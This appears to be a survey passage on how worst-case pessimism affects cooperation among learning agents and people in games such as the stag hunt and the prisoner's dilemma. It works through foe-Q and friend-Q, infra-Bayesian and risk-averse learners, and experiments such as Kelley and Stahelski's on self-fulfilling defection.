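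The same evidence can provoke one opponent and deter another. In one example, a major power considers attacking a smaller country that may have weapons of mass destruction. A fearful leader, worried that the weapons will reach terrorists, is more inclined to attack if the country seems more likely to have them. A greedy leader, who wants the country's natural resources, is less inclined to attack in that case, because the weapons would make an invasion more dangerous. If the smaller country doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, it may do best to conceal whether it is armed.

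Historians have drawn a similar contrast between the world wars. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who writes that the first is often cast as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the second as a failure to deter planned aggression. A policy of expecting the worst and arming in response would feed the first kind of conflict but might prevent the second. (Arming is itself a hawkish act, so this policy differs from the maximin rule, which in a game of substitutes recommends backing down.)

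The means of fighting partly determine which kind of game a conflict resembles. *The strategy and technology of conflict* derives this from a bargaining model, in which aggression is a complement if conflict does the players little harm and striking first brings a large advantage, and a substitute otherwise. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2012), a hawkish extremist can make both sides more aggressive with a public message if their actions are complements, but cannot manipulate them if the actions are substitutes.

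Pessimism can also have benefits outside military settings. Contributions to a public good, such as a shared road, are substitutes if each person has less reason to pay when others pay more. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey find that ambiguity, where players do not know the odds of what others will do, may reduce free-riding. Someone who fears that nobody else will contribute has more reason to contribute.

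### Games that last more than one move

Caution can lower both players' payoffs even in games with no obvious action to label "cooperate" or "defect". Crandall and Goodrich include a game of common interest in which both players get 1 if both choose their first action, 0.5 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. The maximin strategy is to choose the first action with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/3. Two maximin players get only that average, although both want the outcome that would give them 1 each. Randomising protects them against an opponent who would deliberately mismatch, but it also causes many mismatches.

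Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, tested foe-Q and friend-Q on three longer games, played on a three-by-three grid. Two players start in the bottom corners and move one step at the same time each turn. If they try to enter the same cell, neither moves and both lose points, unless the cell is a goal they share. The game ends as soon as either player reaches a goal, but both score if they arrive together.

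- In the first game, each player has its own goal, worth 100 points, in the diagonally opposite corner. A collision costs 1 point.
- In the second, the players share a goal worth 100 points in the middle of the top row. A barrier above each starting cell makes a move straight up fail half the time, while the route through the centre is unobstructed. A collision again costs 1 point.
- The third game has the same shared goal but no barriers, and a collision costs 50 points. If both players begin by moving up the sides, each gets a bonus of 20. A player that begins by moving towards the centre gets 25 instead.

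The first two games resemble the two grid games in Hu and Wellman's (2003) *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They found that the games formed by the table entries in both grids violated the conditions of their convergence proof, although learning consistently converged in the first grid. We therefore can't assume that such games meet either the friend or the foe condition, and a learner whose values converge may still not be playing an equilibrium.

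| Game | Scores of two foe-Q learners | Scores available with better coordination or in an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First: separate goals | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
| Second: barriers | 67, 68 | 100 for one, about 50 for the other |
| Third: like Chicken | 120, 120 | 125 for one, 100 for the other |

In the first game, the foe-Q learners stayed in their corners and never reached the goals. Their paths have to cross, and a hostile opponent could keep heading for the same cell as the learner, who would lose 1 point in each collision. Staying put loses no points, so it has the better worst case. Both players missed out on 100 points by guarding against obstruction that would also have kept the opponent from its own goal.

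The second result fits two players that both try the barriers. On each attempt, there is a 1/4 chance that both get through and score 100, a 1/2 chance that only one does and wins alone, and a 1/4 chance that both fail and try again. A player's expected score $v$ therefore satisfies

$$v = \tfrac14(100) + \tfrac14(100) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14 v, \quad \text{so} \quad v \approx 67.$$

If one player had taken the centre instead, it would have scored 100 for certain and the other would have averaged 50. The cautious pair scored about 15 points less in total but split their points almost equally. A player that heads for the centre risks a collision if the other does the same, while the side route gives it at least an even chance of reaching the goal in time.

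In the third game, both foe-Q learners moved up the sides and collected the bonus of 20 and the 100 for the goal. This outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning neither player could score more without the other scoring less. It is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to the centre and get 125, leaving the other with 100. The learners passed up those 5 extra points because two players who both choose the centre collide and each lose a net 25. Moving up the sides was both the safe action and the cooperative one, as in Chicken.

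Worst-case play thus kept both players from their goals only in the first game, where they risked a loss by setting out and could avoid it by staying put. In the third game, a player on the side route was guaranteed 100 points even if the other took the centre. The same learning rule produced the worst joint result in one grid and the best in another because the risks of cooperating differed.

Friend-Q learners collided endlessly in all three games. In the third, for example, the highest entry in each learner's table is for taking the centre while the other moves up the side. Each expects the other to make way, so both head for the centre, collide and return to where they started. The collision lowers only the table entry for colliding, and friend-Q acts on the highest entry, so both try the same move again. The assumption of goodwill works in the stag hunt because a single joint action is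 best for both players. In the grid games, the players also have to settle who goes where, and neither can work that out by assuming that the other means well.

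## How much pessimism is enough to end cooperation

An agent can be partly pessimistic, falling between foe-Q, which counts only the worst case, and friend-Q, which counts only the best. Moderate pessimism may or may not change what the agent does.

### A weight on the worst case

Suppose an agent estimates the probability $p$ that its partner will cooperate but does not fully trust the estimate. It puts weight $e$ on the worst case and $1-e$ on the estimate. With $e = 0$ it maximises its expected payoff, and with $e = 1$ it follows the maximin rule. In the stag hunt, the worst case is a defecting partner whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth $(1-e)p$ and defecting is worth

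$$(1-e)\left[0.75p + 0.5(1-p)\right] + 0.5e = 0.5 + 0.25(1-e)p.$$

The agent cooperates when

$$(1-e)\,p \geq 2/3.$$

In effect, the player scales down its estimate $p$ that its partner will cooperate and compares the result with the usual threshold of 2/3. Even if it is certain that its partner will cooperate, it defects once its pessimism $e$ exceeds 1/3. This limit falls to about 0.26 at $p = 0.9$ and to about 0.05 at $p = 0.7$.

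In any game where cooperating pays only above a belief threshold $p^*$, the largest weight $e$ on the worst case that still allows cooperation is $1 - p^*/p$. The threshold can be much lower than 2/3. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, a player choosing between tit-for-tat and constant defection loses 0.2 by trusting a constant defector and gains 3.2 by trusting another tit-for-tat player. The threshold is $0.2/3.4$, or about 0.06, so at $p = 0.9$ the player keeps choosing tit-for-tat until $e$ exceeds 0.93. With a discount factor of 0.6, the gain falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the limit on $e$ falls to 0.44. Cooperation can survive more pessimism in longer games because the loss from being exploited once is small compared with the gain from a long run of cooperation.

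In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) train language models to maximize their average payoff with cooperative partners, minus a penalty for what adversarial partners gain at their expense. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this penalty has a weight of 2.4, but a further penalty applies when the two players' joint payoff falls short of the best possible. A heavy weight on exploitation need not rule out cooperation here, since tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round.

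### Which possibilities count

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave partial pessimism a general form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). Their decision-maker has a set $C$ of probability distributions instead of a single one. It values each action at the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives, and picks the action with the highest value:

$$\max_a \min_{q \in C} \mathbb{E}_q\left[u(a,o)\right]$$

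Here $u(a,o)$ is the payoff from action $a$ when the partner does $o$. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about choice. One axiom is that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options finds a mixture of them at least as good, because the mixture can be a hedge. The rule accounts for ambiguity aversion, such as people's preference for betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one whose proportions they do not know.

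In the stag hunt, such an agent cooperates if the lowest probability of cooperation in $C$ is at least 2/3. The weight $e$ corresponds to the set of all mixtures that put weight $1-e$ on the agent's estimate and weight $e$ on any other distribution. The lowest probability of cooperation in that set is $(1-e)p$. If $C$ contains every possible distribution, the lowest probability is 0 and the rule reduces to maximin.

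An agent can instead restrict $C$ to what fits the evidence. Suppose its partner cooperates at a fixed rate, whatever the agent does, and the agent considers only rates within a 95% confidence interval. If the partner has cooperated in 9 of 10 rounds, the interval starts at about 0.60 (by Wilson's method) and the agent defects. After 90 of 100, it starts at about 0.83 and the agent cooperates. An agent that considers every conceivable policy defects in both cases.

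However, a short list of possibilities doesn't help if it still includes a hostile one. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), a young player meets an older one who is either honest or strategic. The young player takes the probability of future cooperation, $q$, as given.

| Young player's payoff | Older player is honest | Older player is strategic | Worst case |
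|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1 + bq$ | $-\ell + bq$ | $-\ell + bq$ |
| **Defect** | $b$ | $bq$ | $bq$ |

In the worst case, cooperating yields exactly $\ell$ less than defecting, so a young player who applies the worst-case rule defects whenever $\ell$ is positive, no matter how small $\ell$ is or how rare strategic opponents are. One who maximises expected payoff may cooperate if honest opponents are common enough.

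### Infra-Bayesian worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that cannot model their surroundings exactly, for example because they share them with other agents as complex as themselves. Such an agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for assigning odds and assumes the worst case when it has none. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind and tested it on choices between two slot-machine arms.

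In one test, an agent chose between two arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step in ways the agent did not know. The agent always chose the second arm because its worst case was better, and would have done so even if the first had kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. The same reasoning would lead a player in a stag hunt to ignore any record of others' cooperation.

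The agent could learn in another test, where it assumed the worst about fewer things. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The agent averaged over which arm was better and assumed the worst only about whether the world was safe or risky. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

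| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented large losses when the alternative was relying on a badly mistaken estimate, and otherwise didn't help. In the mostly safe setting, the median loss from caution equaled that of choosing the worse arm 99 times. These tests measure the effect of caution when the arms do not react to the agent.

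For games between learners, the theory has a proposal and some conjectures. *infra bayesian haggling*, a post about an idea by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop the theory, describes an agent that is pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic across them. A hypothesis specifies which actions the partner might take in each situation. "My partner plays tit-for-tat" allows one action at a time, for instance, while "anything is possible" allows them all. The agent then proceeds as follows:

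1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience contradicts.
2. It values each remaining hypothesis at the payoff it could guarantee itself if that hypothesis were true.
3. It adopts one with the highest value and plays the best policy for it.
4. When an observation contradicts that hypothesis, it starts again.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents each start by assuming they can exploit the other. Both defect, find they were wrong, and move on to less ambitious hypotheses. If their starting hypotheses were similar, they may arrive at mutual cooperation together. But if one lowers its demands much faster than the other, it will probably fall back on the hypothesis that anything is possible, which no observation can contradict, and both will end up defecting.

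The post proves that a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the guaranteed value of any true hypothesis on its list if it can recover from its mistakes. This condition fails if its partner never forgives a defection. The post only conjectures that two such agents end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one of them held to its minimax payoff. With three or more players, some may form a coalition that leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

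The proposed agent can cooperate even though it assumes the worst case, because it tries favourable hypotheses first and considers the worst case only within them. An agent that started with the hypothesis "anything is possible" would defect from the beginning.

### Pessimism about returns and about partners

Designers of multi-agent learners have built in caution about other agents' actions, the environment and the spread of an agent's own returns. Some methods assume the worst case but limit how far it can depart from observed behaviour. M3DDPG, a deep-learning algorithm that Shihui Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains each agent as if all the others, teammates included, would shift their actions a small step in the direction that hurts it most. Its tests were contests between opposing sides, so they provide little evidence about games where all the agents could gain.

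Caution about the spread of returns requires no imagined enemy, but it also works against cooperation in the stag hunt. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, prove this for a stag hunt in which hunting hare always pays the same. They approximate a risk-averse agent's value for an action as its average return minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation. Hunting stag has the more variable return, so the penalty raises the probability of cooperation that the agent needs. In the stag hunt used here, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for cooperating and a quarter of that for defecting, and the condition for cooperating becomes

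$$p - \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)} \geq 2/3.$$

| Estimated probability of cooperation | Largest weight $e$ on the worst case that allows cooperation | Largest penalty $\beta$ on spread that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.33 | No limit |

The two kinds of pessimism differ most when the partner is reliable. If the partner always cooperates, the payoff from cooperating doesn't vary, so even a very risk-averse agent cooperates. But an agent that puts a weight above 1/3 on the worst case defects however reliable the partner is.

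Ganguly and colleagues argue that a learner should give noisy experience less weight in its updates instead of penalising variable returns. Their experiments only weakly support this, because the paper calls the same setting risk-seeking in one place and risk-averse in another.

A third approach penalises an imagined adversary for departing from the partner's real behaviour, as in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*. The agent values an action $a$ at

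$$\min_q \left\{\mathbb{E}_q\left[u(a,o)\right] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(q, p)\right\},$$

where $p$ is now the partner's actual strategy, $q$ is the adversary's version of it, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. A larger $\tau$ makes departures cheaper and the agent more risk-averse. An agent comparing the stag hunt's two actions in this way cooperates only if its partner does so with a probability of at least 0.79 when $\tau$ is 1, or 0.98 when $\tau$ is 5. The threshold never reaches 1, because the adversary cannot use an action that the partner never takes.

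*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) measured the effect of this kind of caution in a longer stag hunt. Its method treats risk from partners separately from risk in the environment, because partners change as they learn while the environment's randomness stays the same. Two agents moved around a nine-by-nine grid, picked up a stag or a hare and then met to collect their payoffs. If both held stags, each got 4. An agent with a hare got 2 whatever the other held, and an agent with a stag got nothing if the other had a hare. Hares were close to the starting points, and stags were in the corners.

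The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stags and earned a combined return of about 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hares and earned about 20. Each setting had only one training run, and the learners used a linear model instead of a deep network, so the exact level of caution at which pairs switched to hares may differ in other systems.

When Gonzales and colleagues made one partner repeat a fixed move some of the time, the cautious pairs kept a higher share of their original return than the stag-hunting pairs did, but their original return was much lower. A stag-hunting pair would have to lose two thirds of its return before it earned as little as an undisturbed cautious pair.

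Reversing the adversary's aim produces an optimistic agent. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the learner evaluates its policy as if the agents' behaviour would change for the better, again with a penalty for departing from what they actually do. In the same stag hunt calculation, optimism of strength 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to about 0.52. Zhang and colleagues report that optimistic learners coordinated better than risk-neutral ones, but they considered only agents with identical rewards, who have no reason to exploit an optimist.

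### Caution that improved the joint result

Gonzales and colleagues also tested their learners in the cooking game. When the partner made a fixed move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the risk-neutral and Nash-based agents kept less than 40%. Moderate risk aversion had only slightly reduced the agents' return in training.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, explain when caution can raise joint payoffs. They study games in which players share a reward but each bears the cost of its own effort. In their simplest example, both players receive 1 if at least one works, and working costs 0.4. A player that works is sure of 0.6, and one that doesn't may get nothing. Working is both the cooperative action and the safe one, like swerving in Chicken, so pessimism about the partner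 encourages it. Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this type with symmetric rewards and finitely many actions, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which one player bears much more of the cost than the other.

They also give an example in which two robots push an object towards a target. Each wants it to arrive but pays for its own effort. If the required force is 1, each robot in equilibrium supplies an average force of

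$$\frac{1}{3 - \tau\epsilon},$$

where $\tau$ is the degree of risk aversion and $\epsilon$ reflects how randomly the robots act. Without risk aversion, each supplies 1/3 and together they fall short. Their combined payoff is highest when each supplies 0.4, which happens at $\tau\epsilon = 0.5$. A robot that fears its partner will slack pushes harder itself, and up to this point both benefit. Beyond it, they spend more on effort than the extra progress is worth.

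Qu and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning by training each agent with a penalised adversary in place of its partner. They tested this method in a kitchen game where moving and colliding had private costs. Standard training always produced one agent that worked and another that avoided moving, and when two of the idle agents from separate runs were paired, little got done. With the adversarial method, both agents contributed, and they earned more than agents with standard training did, both with their training partners and with new ones.

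In a game of tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner. The cautious chasers did slightly worse than the standard ones when they played with the partner and runner from training, but better with unfamiliar players.

Qu and colleagues also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading its partner's. In this task, guarding against a bad partner means checking its reasoning. In all six pairings of models that had not trained together, cautious training raised the share of problems that both models got right, from 71.1% to 84.8% in the best case and from 60.5% to 62.2% in the worst.

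## How the partner's reply makes the assumption come true

In games like the stag hunt, how much an agent loses by defecting out of caution depends on how its partner responds. A partner with a fixed habit doesn't respond, so the agent's assumption about it is true or false whatever the agent does. But a partner that copies, learns or forms expectations can start defecting because the agent did, which makes the worst-case assumption true.

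### A worst-case player and its partners

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects because it assumes its partner will defect earns 1 in the first round against tit-for-tat and 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is equivalent to earning 0.28 every round, compared with 0.6 for cooperating. The player's assumption is false in the first round, when tit-for-tat cooperates, but true afterwards, because tit-for-tat copies the player's defection. The assumption is self-fulfilling because tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating if the player had cooperated.

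The loss is easy to overlook because tit-for-tat does even worse. It gets 0 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, equivalent to 0.18 a round. Anyone who only compares the two players' scores will conclude that caution worked, although both players could have earned more than twice as much.

A partner that learns only from its own rewards can also end up defecting, even though it isn't designed to retaliate as tit-for-tat is. One example is a Q-learner in the stag hunt that considers only the immediate reward and has a learning rate of 0.1. Earlier play with a cooperator has taught it that cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0.75. Against a worst-case player, it gets 0 each time it cooperates, and its estimate for cooperating falls by a tenth. After three rounds that estimate is 0.729, so the learner tries defecting. The reward is 0.5, which lowers the estimate for defecting too.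 The learner switches back and forth for a while, but its estimate for defecting never falls below 0.5. It cooperates for the seventh and last time in round 27, which lowers its estimate for cooperating to 0.48. A cooperative agent would have kept that estimate at 1, so the worst-case player's assumption is again self-fulfilling.

The same learner considers only the immediate reward, so in the prisoner's dilemma it would defect whether the agent always cooperated or always defected. A worst-case assumption about this learner is therefore correct, and the agent's caution does not cause the defection.

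When two worst-case players meet in the stag hunt, each correctly predicts that the other will defect but is wrong about the reason, since neither wants to do harm. Neither player's assumption causes the other to defect, because each would defect even if the other cooperated. But when a designer gives both players the same program, as in self-play, changing the rule changes both players at once, so the designer's choice of a worst-case rule causes the defection that each player assumes.

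### Expectations built from past actions

A partner may also form explicit beliefs. In fictitious play, a player counts how often the other player has cooperated and defected, and treats the share of cooperation as the probability that the other will cooperate next. The counts start at numbers that represent the player's expectations before play, so a player that starts at 3 cooperations and 1 defection puts the initial probability at 0.75. In the stag hunt, the player cooperates if the probability is above 2/3 (we assume it defects at exactly 2/3).

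| Starting counts | First round | Estimates after the first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 3 to 1 | Both cooperate | 0.8 and 0.8 | Both cooperate |
| Both 2 to 2 | Both defect | 0.4 and 0.4 | Both defect |
| One 3 to 1, the other 2 to 2 | The first cooperates, the second defects | 0.6 and 0.6 | Both defect |

In the mixed pair, the willing player stops cooperating after one round. Its cooperation raised the wary player's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, which is still too low for that player to cooperate. Both players now have counts of 3 to 2, so both defect, and every further round lowers their estimates.

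If the wary player in the mixed pair had cooperated, the willing player's estimate would have risen to 0.8 and cooperation would have lasted. The wary player's doubt therefore caused the defection that seemed to justify it. Three rounds of cooperation would have brought the wary player's counts to 5 to 2, an estimate of about 0.71, and it would have cooperated from the fourth round. The same is true of each player in the pair that starts at 2 to 2, so both their expectations are self-fulfilling, even though each began by giving the other an even chance of cooperating rather than assuming the worst.

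Good expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same way. In the pair that starts at 3 to 1, each player cooperates because it expects the other to, and would stop if the other defected once. A player needs much more confidence to win over a wary partner, because it has to cooperate through three defections and still expect cooperation in the fourth round. That takes starting counts of at least 9 to 1.

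These players also misread why their partner defects, which is the other condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Fictitious play treats the partner's past actions as a sample of a fixed habit, so it cannot represent the possibility that the partner defected in response to the player's own actions.

The next table pairs a worst-case player with each kind of learner in the stag hunt. The payoffs are discounted averages per round, with a discount factor of 0.9.

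| Partner | Agent always defects | Agent always cooperates | Would cooperating have changed the partner's conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner used to cooperation | 0.60 | 1 | Yes |
| Belief learner starting at 3 to 1 | 0.53 | 1 | Yes |
| Belief learner starting at 2 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | Yes, from the fourth round |
| Another worst-case player | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The damage becomes harder to repair with time. Because the belief threshold is 2/3, a belief learner needs to see two cooperative rounds to offset each defection. If the agent defects for three rounds against a partner that started at 3 to 1, it must then cooperate for six rounds before the partner joins in. Switching to cooperation at that point yields an average of 0.53 a round, slightly more than the 0.5 from continuing to defect. After four rounds of defection, the agent would have to cooperate for eight, and the average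 falls to 0.43. By then, acting on a worst-case assumption that started out false has made continued defection better than switching to constant cooperation, even for an agent that understands its partner perfectly. Tit-for-tat has a much shorter memory, so it cooperates again after a single round of cooperation.

People can also be slow to forgive. Kelley's *Persuasive Communication in Functional Organizations*, a 1968 report on his experiments, describes a game in which cards determined which of two players deserved a reward. Only one player could see the cards, and the other could either trust that player's report or check it, which reduced both players' earnings. A preset sequence of actions replaced the player who could see the cards. When the sequence began with lies and then became completely honest, participants kept checking at the high rate they had adopted early on. When the honest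 period came first, they checked less overall and both sides earned more. If an agent starts out hostile and relaxes later, its partner may therefore stay guarded.

### Competitive people and their view of others

Kelley's report also includes a study of the whole sequence in people, which he conducted with Anthony Stahelski. They asked participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to state privately how cooperative they intended to be. Some intended to cooperate strongly, some tentatively and some not at all. Kelley and Stahelski then formed pairs with different combinations of intentions, and interrupted the games several times to ask each player to judge the other's intentions. Observers also judged the players' intentions.

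Non-cooperators behaved much the same with every partner, and others judged their intentions better than chance in every kind of pair. Cooperators moved towards their partner's behaviour, and others judged cooperators' intentions better than chance only when both players had the same intention. In most of the errors, others attributed the partner's intention to the cooperator, so a cooperator who played with a non-cooperator tended to look like a non-cooperator.

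The change was incomplete, because cooperators were still more likely to go on cooperating after the other player had failed to reciprocate. In mixed pairs, they also reported more difficulty keeping to their original intentions and held their partners more responsible for how the game went. The non-cooperators did not see that difference in responsibility.

Kelley concluded from this that cooperative people come to believe that people vary, because in daily life they meet cooperation from some partners and hostility from others. Non-cooperators meet mostly non-cooperation because they provoke it. They can't see how their partners behave with other people, so they conclude that most people are like them. *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (Kelley and Stahelski, 1970) developed this argument, which later psychologists called the triangle hypothesis,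 as an alternative to the idea that competitive people simply project their own motives onto everyone else.

Their evidence for the last step was indirect. They inferred the difference in beliefs from earlier games and then looked for it in research on authoritarian attitudes. People who scored high on a questionnaire about these attitudes played more competitively and were more likely to think that others shared their views. This correlation fits the triangle hypothesis, but projection would produce it too.

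The study is also weak evidence that worst-case assumptions lead players to defect in the first place. All the non-cooperators had chosen to maximise their own scores regardless of the other player's, so greed is enough to explain why they defected. The study is much better evidence that cooperative partners stop cooperating after a defection, and that the defector does not recognise their own part in this.

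Later research has confirmed that partners reply in this way. In *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, Van Lange and Visser (1999) analysed the choices of 135 people who each played against three programmed partners: one that always cooperated, one that played tit-for-tat and one that always defected. They first sorted the participants by how they divided points between themselves and another person. Prosocial participants favoured high and equal payoffs for both, individualists favoured a high payoff for themselves, and competitors favoured the largest lead over the other person. The table gives the average number of cooperative choices out of four.

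| Participants | Cooperative partner | Tit-for-tat | Partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 prosocial | 2.80 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| 39 individualist | 2.86 | 2.54 | 1.03 |
| 31 competitive | 2.30 | 1.68 | 0.64 |

Even prosocial participants mostly stopped cooperating with a partner that always defected. Competitors earned slightly more than the other participants against one that always cooperated. They fell furthest behind the others against tit-for-tat, which copied a player's previous move, averaging 2.5 points while prosocial participants averaged 13.3.

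Van Lange and Visser also let participants choose among five versions of the game, which differed in how strongly each player's payoff depended on the other's action. Participants chose less dependence when the partner always defected. The two-action games don't allow this response. A player who can withdraw does not have to choose between submitting to exploitation and fighting back. Withdrawal limits the losses from a hostile relationship, but it also gives up most of what cooperation could have brought.

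A meta-analysis of 33 studies with 4,793 participants also supports the difference in beliefs (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018, *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*). In every study, prosocial participants expected more cooperation than individualists and competitors did, by between 0.07 and 0.96 standard deviations. Individualists and competitors did not differ significantly from each other.

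Pletzer and colleagues excluded studies like Kelley and Stahelski's from this main analysis, because asking people to choose a goal for the game is close to asking them how they will play it, but they list the results separately. In one of Kelley and Stahelski's 1970 experiments, with 219 participants, those who chose cooperative goals expected more cooperation from a typical person by 0.99 standard deviations. In the other, with 101 participants, the difference was 0.39 standard deviations and its confidence interval included zero. Seven later experiments with the same method all found a difference in the same direction, and only one had a confidence interval that included zero.

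However, the replications do not establish where these beliefs come from, and a competitive person may have expected competition before ever provoking it. Two of the three explanations that Pletzer and colleagues discuss involve projection, in which people judge others' dispositions by their own. In one, everyone does this to a similar degree, and in the other, individualists do it most. All three explanations predict that cooperative people will expect more cooperation, so the meta-analysis can't show which is right.

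Kelley's report describes a further experiment on whether people judge a partner better when they think about their own influence. Participants who intended to cooperate only tentatively played with the experimenters' confederate, who followed a cooperative program that was easy to influence. After ten rounds, the experimenters told some participants that the other player was following their lead, told others that she was not, and told the rest nothing about influence. Tentative results suggested that both informed groups judged her intentions more accurately than the third group. Since the informed groups did equally well despite being told opposite things, the benefit may have come from thinking about influence at all rather than from knowing who was influencing whom.

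### Greed and action shadowing

Learning agents can also reach mutual defection without assuming the worst, for example when they are greedy and short-sighted. In *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games*, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2005) describe a learner that estimates its partner's current behaviour and chooses the best response to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this learner defects to exploit a cooperative partner, without accounting for the partner then defecting too. 't Hoen and colleagues argue that every leading algorithm of the time, except one by Crandall and Goodrich, would end in mutual defection against a copy of itself.

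Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same problem in agents that repeatedly adjust their policies to raise their own expected return. Across 50 training runs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these agents, each treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, mostly learned to defect. When both agents accounted for how the other would learn, they learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

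Greed plays no part in the stag hunt, but ordinary Q-learners can still fail there because of what Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, call action shadowing. Such a learner's single estimate for each of its own actions averages over everything the partner did at the time:

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,Q(a,o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the partner takes action $o$ when the agent takes action $a$. Early in training, two learners may both choose at random. In the stag hunt, the average payoff is then 0.5 for cooperating, because the partner cooperates half the time, and 0.625 for defecting. Each learner comes to prefer defection, although mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than a defector can get. As they defect more often, cooperating looks even worse to both. A worst-case assumption creates a similar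 loop, but here neither learner has assumed anything about the other's intentions.

Fulda and Ventura expect the problem especially in games that punish failed attempts to coordinate. They note that an agent can avoid it by keeping a separate estimate for each combination of actions, as in friend-or-foe Q-learning. This removes the averaging but does not guarantee cooperation. Foe-Q has separate estimates and still defects in the stag hunt because it acts on the worst of them. In games without chance events, an agent can also avoid the problem by remembering only the highest reward each action has ever brought. Its estimate for cooperating then stays at 1 after a single success, however many failures follow.

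A partner that always cooperates can help to separate the three causes:

| Agent paired with a constant cooperator | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case player | Defects | Defects |
| Short-sighted best responder | Cooperates | Defects |
| Q-learner that had undervalued cooperation | Cooperates after enough trials | Defects if it ignores future rewards |

Only the worst-case player keeps defecting in the stag hunt. The records of two defecting agents can't show this difference, because all three types can produce identical records.

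### When hostility does not spread

Expecting a hostile opponent can also make someone more accommodating. In the negotiation experiments in *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (2003), people predicted that they would become more competitive if they faced a very competitive opponent. Negotiators who actually expected such an opponent became less competitive and set less ambitious limits on the deals they would accept. As in Chicken, their pessimism led them to give way rather than provoke a fight, though they may have ended up with worse deals.

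Cooperation can also grow between people who rarely cooperate at first. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes an experiment that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for 300 rounds without knowing how long it would last. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player gained 10 and the other lost 10. Players cooperated about 30% of the time in rounds 51 to 100, but more than 50% of the time in the last 50 rounds.

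Cooperation did not fall from that low starting point, as it should have if hostility always bred more hostility. The length of the game helps to explain why. Losing 10 points once is a small risk compared with hundreds of rounds of mutual gain. If a player must choose either tit-for-tat or constant defection for all 300 rounds, tit-for-tat has the higher expected total if there is even a 1.5% chance that the partner chooses it too. Players also still cooperated in some rounds, which gave their partners something to reciprocate. A strict worst-case player would never have cooperated. However, the average does not rule out self-fulfilling hostility in individual pairs, since some could have stayed at mutual defection while others learned to cooperate.

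In a later computerised experiment by H. Danieli, cooperation depended heavily on keeping the same partner. Erev and Roth report that fixed pairs reached 65% cooperation in the last 50 rounds, compared with 15% when she shuffled partners within groups of four after every round. In a fixed pair, a player who cooperates benefits if the partner reciprocates. With shuffling, the benefit may go to someone else, and a player who has just met a defector may retaliate by defecting against a cooperator.

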